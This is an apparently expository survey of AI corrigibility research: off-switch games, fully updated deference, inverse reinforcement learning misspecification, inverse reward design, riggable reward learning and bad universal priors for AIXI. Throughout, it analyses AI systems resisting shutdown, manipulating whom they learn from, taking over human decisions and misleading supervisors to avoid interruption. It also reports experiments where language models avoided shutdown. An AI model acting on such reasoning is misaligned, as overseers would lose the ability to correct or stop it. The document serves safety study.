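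A wrong prior is less harmful than the sign error when there is an off switch, because the shutdown order acts as a second instruction. If that order is as reliable as the first instruction and its errors are independent, the robot obeys unless its prior on θ = 1 was below about 1 in 990,000. Hard-coding obedience would make a robot with a lower prior obey, but that robot would still take a detour around the switch if it could. The robot's choices to obey and to take the detour both depend on whether it values the human's decision above its own. If an error in the first instruction carries over to the shutdown order, the second order adds no information and the threshold returns to 1 in 10,150.

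### More than one round

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down gives up no future opportunities. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, A and B. The robot proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, the robot would infer that A is harmful and comply. With 99 rounds left, B might still be useful, and the robot can find out by asking. If asking does no harm and uses up nothing of value, any nonzero prior probability that B is good gives the robot a reason to stay on.

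A third answer, "wait", solves this version of the problem. It lets the human reject A without ending the game, so an order to shut down implies that B is no good either. The robot complies, provided it trusts her to use "wait" and "shut down" correctly.

That trust is harder to justify in a longer game. People will make more mistakes judging a plan that covers many rounds than judging a single action, so the robot will defer less. Splitting the plan into small steps makes each answer more reliable, but longer games then require more questions, and even a small penalty for each question can lead the robot to skip some.

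Some researchers regard these failures as mild and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A robot that ignores a shutdown order in such a game usually pauses or asks about something else, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human just refused. That seems right as long as the robot takes a refusal as strong evidence against the action. Carey's faulty robot and a robot with a prior below 1 in 10,150 don't, so both go ahead with the refused action.

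### When the robot has finished learning

Even a robot with a reasonable prior will eventually run out of things to learn about its user. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about this stage, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is the best-known objection to relying on uncertainty for corrigibility.

In the example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely, and no outcome is close to the best for all three. It believes that humans know which function is right and will pursue it fairly well. While the AI is acting on the first function, its programmers move to switch it off, so it rules that function out. It could now pursue the second or the third, aim for a compromise between them, or shut down and let the humans take over. If the compromise would score 40 out of 100 under either remaining function, and the less capable but better informed humans would score 60, the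 AI does better by shutting down.

But the AI could instead avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If this would score 95, it is better than leaving things to the humans. The AI can foresee this while it is still uncertain, so it may resist shutdown long before it has finished learning.

Designers can't keep the AI deferring to humans by limiting what it learns. The AI defers only because it believes that what humans do depends on the right utility function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If their behaviour revealed nothing about the function, the AI would have no reason to defer to them. Uncertainty that no observation can resolve doesn't help either, because the AI averages over it and treats the average as a fixed goal.

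In the long run, the outcome depends on the goal that the prior and the update rule settle on once the AI has all the evidence it can reasonably get. Arbital calls this goal T. If T is close to what people want, an AI that can't be switched off may do little harm. If T is far from what people want, the AI's initial uncertainty has at best delayed its conflict with them. The AI would also resist attempts to replace its prior with one that leads to a different goal.

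Defenders of assistance games reply that the example assumes a bad prior. If the human's true utility function is one of the three, and the AI would serve it better by staying on, then switching the AI off would be a mistake by the human's own standards. If the AI is wrong about this, it has a false belief, and more capable systems should have fewer false beliefs. On this view, the real problem is misspecification, which can make almost any design fail.

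The weak point of this reply is its appeal to capability. The AI's prior and update rule determine what counts as evidence about human goals. If they lead the AI to infer the wrong goal, it has not made a mistake by its own standards, and better reasoning will only make it reach the same conclusion sooner.

Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed assistance games, debated this with Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell said that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every other goal zero probability. He added that a slightly wrong utility function would be acceptable, because if pursuing it still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without help. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring once it expects no more evidence worth collecting,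 which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that an AI using any learning rule people can currently state would still be far from human values at that point.

In Carey's game, when the robot's prior on the true value is 1 in 20,000, the outcome depends on whether the human's errors are independent. If they are, a few more orders correct the robot, as Russell would expect. If errors can persist from one order to the next, the robot's probability for the true value levels off at about 1%, and it overrules her. A nonzero prior on the true value is therefore not enough to ensure that she can correct the robot, even if the robot never becomes certain of anything.

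Yudkowsky's broader claim about every available rule is an unproven judgement. Russell's 99.9% figure refers to results, and a designer can't infer results from how small the error in a formula looks. Carey's faulty formula, for example, differs from the true one by a single character.

If Yudkowsky is right, designers who make a system uncertain about human goals still have to write a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit. Many of them wanted corrigibility so that they wouldn't have to solve that problem first. Uncertainty could still be a useful stopgap if the limit is far away, or if the science of human behaviour advances as fast as AI. Designers could also let a system learn people's preferences before giving it any power, and inspect what it has learned, though this would probably leave some uncertainty.

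### Checking the model before trusting it

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in every round and may disobey. They proved that a robot that has a correct model and acts on its posterior mean does better than a blindly obedient one whenever the human makes mistakes. The robot also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right, which is how fully updated deference turns out when the robot's model is correct.

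They then ran simulations with ten actions and faulty models of what the human valued. Robots whose models lacked some of the features she cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the best possible performance. If designers aren't sure what people care about, a prior with too broad a support is therefore safer than one with too narrow a support.

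Milli and colleagues also considered a robot that ignores the prior and acts on whichever goal makes the human's orders most probable. If the human's errors follow the assumed noise model and the size of the robot's estimates is limited, this robot follows her first order whenever some possible goal would justify it. A robot that uses the whole posterior might refuse the same order if its prior gives very little probability to the goals that would justify it.

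One test for faulty models relies on this property. The robot obeys for a trial period, and for each order it checks whether the goal that best explains that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions match for nearly every order, the robot starts using its own judgement. Otherwise it keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, robots with missing features did better than they had without the test, and other robots eventually did as well as before. The general method of combining obedience with independent judgement is called policy mixing.

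The test would probably catch Carey's sign error, since no value of θ could lead the faulty robot to play safe. It would miss the prior of 1 in 20,000, because θ = 1 explains the human's order well. The test can detect when a goal is missing from the prior's support, but not when the prior gives it too little weight.

Carey objects that the test also relies on other parts of the model. Suppose the human chooses between a good action and a bad one, but the robot can't tell them apart and always performs the bad one. During the trial, the robot appears to predict her choices perfectly, so it passes. It then performs the bad action in every round. If the good action was shutting down, the robot permanently ignores her orders to shut down. Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on a small separate module, simple enough to verify, which the rest of the system has no incentive to damage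 or avoid.

### Deference that does not come from uncertainty

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a goal in its own right. The agent has five utilities, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. It maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh failing to wait for approval.

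Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, with task payoffs between −1 and 1, satisfy the paper's conditions if the smallest harmful side effect gets the full penalty. With these weights, an agent that acts without asking loses 14 points on the first utility and could gain at most 13 on honesty, side effects and the task together. It therefore waits even if certain that the action is good, and neither a sign error in the task reward nor a bad prior over human goals changes this. A sign error in the first utility would be disastrous, but one short rule is easier to check than a whole prior.

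The paper proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent, so waiting does not ensure a good result. The guarantee of benefit depends on two further assumptions, that the human refuses every action she should expect to be worse than shutdown and that shutting down at once would do no harm on average.

In practice the agent would have to learn these utilities. The paper bounds the probability of failure in a single round by a multiple of the errors in learning and planning. With the weights above and perfect planning, this bound would stay below 1% only if the learned total were within about 0.001 of the true total in every possible situation, on a scale from −20 to 12.

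The single-round guarantee improves on deference that depends on the prior, but the guarantee for many rounds is much narrower. Its conditions can hold only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, and the bound on failure then grows at least tenfold with every extra round. An agent that discounts the future this heavily would be of little use for long projects, where the incentive to avoid shutdown is probably strongest.

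*Corrigibility Transformation* also changes the agent's goal so that the agent neither prevents nor causes a shutdown button press, but otherwise pursues its original aim.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance so much that designers should first ask how likely resistance is. Nayebi's agent, for instance, asks for approval even when it knows the answer. Thorstad considers the evidence of dangerous resistance weak. In the most thorough experiment he discusses, the three most capable of thirteen language models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials to finish a list of maths problems. A plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. In another study, of three leading models, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance.

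These results are encouraging for ordinary tasks, but they provide little evidence about deference based on uncertainty, because the experimenters did not give the models an explicit prior over anyone's goals. The models also had no strong reason in these tasks to think that the person asking for shutdown was mistaken, which is the belief that makes Carey's robots disobey.

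## Learning rewards from behaviour: when the prior decides the answer

The robots in assistance games learn a person's goal mainly from her orders. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends this to anything she does, and looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour. Bayesian IRL needs a prior over reward functions and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how likely each action is under a given reward function. But different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then the choice between them depends on the prior, even with unlimited data.

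### Two rewards that fit the same behaviour

Suppose a woman can walk to work through a park, which takes 10 minutes and exposes her to 10 units of noise, or along a main road, which takes 20 minutes and exposes her to 20. The learner considers two rewards. The time reward subtracts a point for every minute, and the quiet reward subtracts a point for every unit of noise. Under both, the park is worth −10 and the road −20, so both predict the same choices, including the same rate of mistakes. If the prior gives the time reward 80%, the posterior still gives it 80% after the learner has watched her for a thousand mornings.

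Then building work raises the noise in the park to 20 units, and the city bans cars from the main road, which lowers the noise there to 10. A robot now has to pick her route. The park scores higher under the time reward and the road scores higher under the quiet reward, and the thousand mornings of data don't affect which route the robot picks. With a prior of 80% on the time reward, it expects −12 from the park and −18 from the road, so it picks the park. With a prior of 40%, it would have expected −16 from the park and −14 from the road, and picked the road.

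If the robot let her choose for herself under the new conditions, it would soon find out which reward was right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that observing a person in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity if the person acts rationally. They study a different ambiguity, which can remain after any number of environments because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

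### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. Even then the observer can't rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. For example, the woman in the park may dislike long walks and choose well, or she may love them and choose badly every morning.

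Most people would dismiss the second story as far-fetched. A prior that favours simple explanations, such as the universal prior, looks like a natural way to express that judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything;
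- a fully rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a fully anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, with the negative of that reward.

The proof starts from a program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs above. If those lines take c bits, each absurd pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. An AI acting on the first pair would have no reason to do anything. With the second it would copy the person, including her mistakes, and with the third it would do anything except what she would have done.

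The pair a sensible observer wants is probably much longer. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why the last digits of a social security number shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that across and within cultures, and even with their own earlier opinions. If the sensible pair is 100 bits longer than an absurd one, the odds against it start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 under a universal prior and never change.

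Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, but another of their results doesn't depend on it. Reversing both the planner and the reward doesn't change the behaviour and takes only a few bits to describe, so a person's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple. An agent that gave the two rewards equal probability would be indifferent between all actions, because the rewards cancel out. If the opposite reward were one bit shorter, the odds would be two to one in its favour, and an agent weighing only these two would work against the person.

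Someone could choose a programming language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol, but they would already need to know that pair to design the language. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help either, since the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the behaviour it reproduces.

Rival explanations that fit all the data are usually harmless in science. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by one of the paper's authors, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity requires. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation can tell them apart, and a physicist could use either. Two accounts of what people want can also make the same predictions, yet an AI that maximises one may act very differently from an AI that maximises the other. A reader of the post gave heroin as an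 example: people who try it act as if they want it, so an AI could treat everyone else's refusal to try it as a mistake.

### Normative assumptions and other data

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The paper's term for these is normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. In Bayesian terms, an assumption about rationality is a prior over planners, and without one the likelihood of a reward has no definite value:

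P(behaviour | reward) = sum over planners of P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(planner)

Such a prior helps, but lasting mistakes limit how much the learner gains from repeated observations, as they did with repeated orders in the assistance game. If the prior gives 99% to a planner that always chooses well and 1% to one that always chooses badly, watching the woman in the park for a thousand mornings multiplies the odds that she dislikes long walks by 99, the same factor as watching her for one.

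Another source of data is the procedure behind the behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want money and be going by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. Anyone who could read her decision procedure and see that it computed odds from the cards would know that she wanted money. With a real brain, an observer would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards, which is itself a hard problem.

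Most practical work tries to improve the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes models with built-in biases, such as an excessive preference for rewards that come soon. It also describes experiments in which a more accurate model reduced the error in the inferred reward. Other researchers tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

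### Errors in the likelihood

In the park example, the behavioural model was right and the learner's conclusion depended on the weights it gave to the two rewards. Those weights are the prior, and leaving a reward off the list is also an error in the prior. The likelihood includes assumptions about the person's noise level, her biases, how she discounts the future and what she expects her actions to lead to. It also includes the prior over planners, once the learner has averaged over it. The difference matters because more data can correct a badly weighted prior but not a wrong likelihood.

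In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the likelihood the three usual behavioural models tolerate. They assumed unlimited data and asked whether the learner would still identify the best plans or, as a stricter test, rank all possible plans correctly. The first model assumes that people always act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people may take any action, with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people balance reward against keeping their choices varied.

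| Assumed model | Wrong noise level | Other errors, if the best action is still the most frequent | Wrong discount rate or transition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Boltzmann rationality | ranking of all plans is right | best plans are right | no guarantee |
| Maximum causal entropy | ranking of all plans is right | no general guarantee | no guarantee |

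A wrong noise level is harmless because it only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward. If the learner thinks people are twice as noisy as they are, it concludes that they care twice as much about everything, and no ranking changes. (It could still matter if the robot compared the result with something measured separately, such as a fixed penalty for asking a question.)

The discount rate is how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate explain the problem using an environment with three places. The numbers here are not from their paper. A woman can take a shortcut worth 1 point or a detour with two legs. Under the plain reward, both legs are worth nothing. Under the loan reward, the first leg gives her 900 points and the second takes away 1,000. If she values a point one step later at 0.9 points now, the detour is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 under the loan reward,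 the same as under the plain reward. She therefore behaves the same under either reward and, if she is Boltzmann-rational, takes the shortcut 73% of the time.

Now suppose the loan reward is the true one, and the learner assumes a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9. It calculates that the loan is worth 10 points, so it expects someone with the loan reward almost never to take the shortcut. Each time she does, the odds on the plain reward rise by a factor of about 5,900. Even prior odds of a million to one in favour of the loan reward would usually be overturned within three days. The learner then believes that the second leg is harmless, and a robot that has to send her along only that leg will lose her 1,000 points without counting the loss.

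*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any error in the discount rate, however small, can make the learned reward about as far off as an unrelated one for some true rewards. This applies to all three models above and to any environment where actions affect what happens next. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward.

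The same result holds for the transition model, which describes where each action leads. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery floor is equally likely to land a person straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Steps to the left have the same values with the sign reversed. Under both rewards, a step to the right on the slippery floor is worth 1 on average, so people with either reward head right. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, people with the second reward go left. A learner that wrongly believes the slippery floor is dry will see everyone head right, conclude that they all have the first reward, and steer people with the second reward the wrong way once the floor dries.

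These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how common they are. The loan reward, for instance, consists of two huge amounts that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance can remove the problem. If only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount rate no longer affects which plans are best. A prior can make problematic rewards unlikely instead of ruling them out. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to a set without bad cases, and the learner picks from that set whenever something in it fits. The learner then gets an acceptable answer with at least 95% probability, despite the wrong discount rate. A good prior can therefore make up for an error in the likelihood, but the designer has to know a lot about the true reward beforehand.

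### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function by hand instead of having the robot learn it from behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and account for the particular environments the designer had in mind when writing it. Similarly, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward as a random variable and the written one as an approximation to it.

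In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She prefers it to stay off the grass, and she never thinks of lava. The robot assumes that she chose her reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environment she designed it for:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true reward earned in the design environment by a robot that follows the written one)

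The constant k is larger when the robot assumes she is more competent. The robot normalises this likelihood over all the rewards she could have written, then multiplies it by its prior over true rewards. Since the design environment has no lava, two true rewards that differ only in whether they penalise lava make her written reward equally probable. The posterior on the value of lava therefore equals the prior. The same tie occurred in the park example, but here it is useful because it keeps the robot from inferring that lava is acceptable just because Alice's reward doesn't mention it.

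A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose its prior gives a 10% chance that lava is worth −10, a 10% chance that it is worth +10, and an 80% chance that it is worth nothing. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava to save a couple of points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of rewards from the posterior and plan for the worst one in the sample. With 50 draws, the sample almost certainly includes the −10, and the robot goes around. If the prior gave the −10 only one chance in a thousand, the sample would include it about 5% of the time, so a nonzero prior probability is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava reliably.

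In simulations on small grid maps, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This was also true when it had no lava sensor and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. All the methods did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes classified lava as the target.

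The robot is cautious about anything new, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the designer would need to answer follow-up questions. They also warned that the method can't work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its colour values and considered only rewards that are weighted sums of them, probably none of those rewards would match what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also takes a prior over true rewards as given.

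The likelihood can fail here too. If the robot wrongly believes the map Alice designed for had lava, it will read the missing penalty as a sign that she doesn't mind lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them in one posterior. That gives her more chances to think of lava. But the method treats the written rewards as independent once the true reward is fixed, so if she repeats the same oversight, the robot counts each repeat as new evidence.

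### Learners that steer their own learning

An agent that acts while it learns can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this using the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whichever goal is named by the first parent asked. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and is worth 10 points, while the doctor's is worth 1. The child's prior about what the parents will say determines whether the child can gain by choosing whom to ask.

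If the child is sure that the parents agree, but not on what, then asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, the learner's belief about the reward has to follow from its belief about the world:

P(reward | history) = sum over worlds of P(reward | world) × P(world | history)

If the child is sure that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can shift the reward it expects to end up with. A riggable learner may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother carried a penalty of 1 point under both goals, the child would still ask her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor.

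In the intermediate case, all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The child expects even odds of either goal whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the process. But if the parents disagree, its goal still depends on whom it asks rather than on a settled fact. Such a process can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is rewarded for winning, where a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards for the two colours. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, but after the swap the program is rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

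They also trained agents on a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracted 0.1. The father stood nearer, but the mother's answer defined the correct goal. Before asking either parent, an agent gave each goal a 50% probability, whatever its prior implied about the answers.

| Prior about the parents' answers | What the agent learned to do | Its average reward by the correct goal | Reward of a counterfactual learner |
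|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, either answer equally likely | ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| All four combinations equally likely | ask the father | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | ask the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent's prior already implies that the correct goal is to become a doctor, but its update rule doesn't use this information until a parent speaks. The agent therefore does better, by its own estimate, if it never asks. An ordinary Bayesian learner whose goal depended only on the state of the world would have drawn the conclusion immediately. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so real systems can easily end up with a flawed rule like this.

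An AI may also have reason to change the behaviour it learns from. In an appendix to their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can change what a person does. If its prior gives some weight to the possibility that her changed behaviour would show what she really wants, the AI may gain by giving her wishes that are easy to satisfy. If she sometimes makes mistakes, even an AI that is certain of her present reward would gain by taking over her decisions.

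The counterfactual learner in the table is Armstrong and colleagues' remedy. It pursues the goal that the mother would have named if the agent had followed a fixed default plan, which here is to walk straight to her. Nothing the agent does can change what she would have said, so it has no reason to manipulate or avoid her. But it relies on its prior to estimate her answer. In the third row it is certain that she would say banker, so it goes for the money without asking. If that prior were wrong, the ordinary learner would at least have found out, because it has to hear her answer.

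## An agent that learns any computable world: AIXI and bad universal priors

The reward learners described so far were uncertain mainly about a person. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, receives its reward directly as a number and is uncertain about the rest of the world. Its universal prior gives every computable world a nonzero probability. But someone still has to choose the universal Turing machine used to measure program length, and Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad choice can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour, as long as that behaviour keeps earning some reward.

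### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments: programs that take actions as input and return observations and rewards, possibly with some randomness. It then works as follows:

1. It gives every environment a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of program length.
2. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule on everything it has seen.
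3. It calculates the value of every policy, a policy being a rule that fixes the next action after any history. The value is the average future reward across all environments, by their current weights, with later rewards counting for less.
4. It takes the first action of the best policy and starts again from step 2.

Suppose only two deterministic programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the weights are 80% and 20%. A policy that would earn 0.3 per step in the first environment and 0.9 in the second has a value of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.

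Because the universal prior is incomputable, AIXI is only a theoretical benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. The paper also calls this prior "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory motivates it. That theory gives reasons to prefer short programs, but no reason to choose one machine over another for measuring their length.

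### Why the machine matters more for actions

The choice of UTM has a limited effect on prediction. If a deterministic program generates a sequence, the number of errors made by a predictor with a universal prior is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program. Changing the UTM alters program lengths by at most a constant, so it adds at most a constant number of errors. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that theorists in the field prove only theorems that hold for every UTM.

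Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can have no such theorem, because an agent sees only what follows from the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever, like the delivery robot's belief about the lift.

### The dogmatic prior

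Take any computable policy π, a small number ε and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which is the weighted average of all the environments. Now add one more environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ would. Once the agent deviates, ν pays a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The weights in a universal prior may add up to less than one, so only their ratio matters. Rescaled to add up to one, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Every environment in ξ still has some weight, so the new prior is also universal. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

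With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment ν starts with a weight of 0.909 and the ordinary mixture with 0.091. If the agent follows π for a million steps, both assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the likelihoods cancel and the weight of ν is still 0.909.

Following π has the same value under ν and ξ, so the agent values it as an ordinary AIXI would. Deviating from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent values deviating at no more than 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091. Following π is therefore the only optimal action whenever its value under ξ is more than 0.1.

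Suppose an agent has two levers, and π is the policy of always pulling the left one. The left lever gives a reward of 0.2 each time, and the right one would give 0.9. Even if the ordinary mixture assigned probability 1 to both figures, the agent would value the right lever at only 0.091 × 0.9 = 0.082. So it pulls the left lever forever and gets less than a quarter of the reward available. If the left lever's reward dropped to 0.05, the agent would try the right lever, and the first reward from it would rule out ν.

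Leike and Hutter apply the construction to an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent earns 1/3 on average, while random guesses would earn 1/2. (An agent that looked only one step ahead would escape, because a guess that it expects to be wrong is worth nothing and leaves it with nothing to lose.)

The change to the machine is small. With ε = 0.1, programs written for the ordinary machine need only 4 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. A pure predictor that switched from ξ to ξ′ would add at most about 3.5 bits to its total log loss, however long the sequence. The agent with the levers, however, loses 0.7 reward at every step.

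### The indifference and Gödel priors

The indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, say 1,000 steps with two possible actions at each. The machine that defines the prior reads the first 1,000 bits of any program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. Those bits are random under the universal prior, and the agent never knows the next one, so the environment receives a random action at each step whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same value, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

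*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds the Gödel prior, which disables AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl runs a program only if it comes with a proof that the program never overstates the value of its own policy. The Gödel prior uses a machine that behaves exactly like the ordinary one, except that it also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a value of 2, above the maximum possible value of 1.

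If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds. But a proof that any program's claims are honest would also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms can't prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore approves no programs and has no policy to run. Leike points out that other approximations to AIXI don't use these proofs, so they avoid this particular failure.

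### Measures of intelligence that depend on the machine

The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, is the average reward a policy earns across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if that prior is defined with the same universal Turing machine as its own, but its score can be close to the lowest possible if the machines differ.

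Suppose the test gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of universal machine.

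AIXI is Pareto optimal, which was another claim made in its favor, but so is every other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the given policy does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

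### Harmless and harmful policies

The dogmatic construction works for any computable policy π that keeps earning enough reward. The policy might be to describe each plan to a supervisor and wait for approval, or to tell the supervisor whatever prevents an interruption. So if a computable policy can do something and still earn enough reward, a theorem that AIXI never does it can't hold for all universal priors. The theorem has to specify the universal machine that defines the prior, or at least rule some machines out.

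While the agent follows π, it predicts what happens next exactly as ordinary AIXI would in its place, so its accurate predictions would not reveal which policy the prior protects. A tester would have to find out what the agent expects from actions it has never taken.

A designer could try to use the dogmatic prior for safety, but the agent follows the safe policy only while that policy's expected reward stays above a threshold ε. If a supervisor refused so many plans that waiting for approval had an expected reward of only 0.05, an agent with ε = 0.1 might stop waiting. Setting ε to 0.001 lowers the threshold a hundredfold and adds only 6 bits to the translation. A larger problem is that the designer must already have written the safe policy as a program that covers every situation, so an agent that follows it adds little. Some designers use the agent's expectation of low reward more selectively,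 to make it hand control to a mentor.

### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

Nobody would choose to build AIXI on such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that these UTMs should count as unnatural. There is also reason to expect better from an ordinary machine, because a program that punishes every departure from a policy is about as long as one that rewards every departure. The two should roughly offset each other unless someone has designed the machine to favour the punishment.

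It is much harder to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can imitate each other with short translation programs. Leike's figures for the three bad priors, with example values filled in, suggest that this test would catch only one of them reliably:

| Prior | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on the bad machine | What the reverse translation must include, besides the ordinary machine |
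|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic, ε = 0.1 | 4 | the policy and ε |
| Indifference, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | the number of steps |
| Gödel | 0 | the axioms of arithmetic |

If the protected policy is simple, such as doing nothing, the dogmatic machine is close to the ordinary one in both directions. The test also depends on which reference machine someone chooses.

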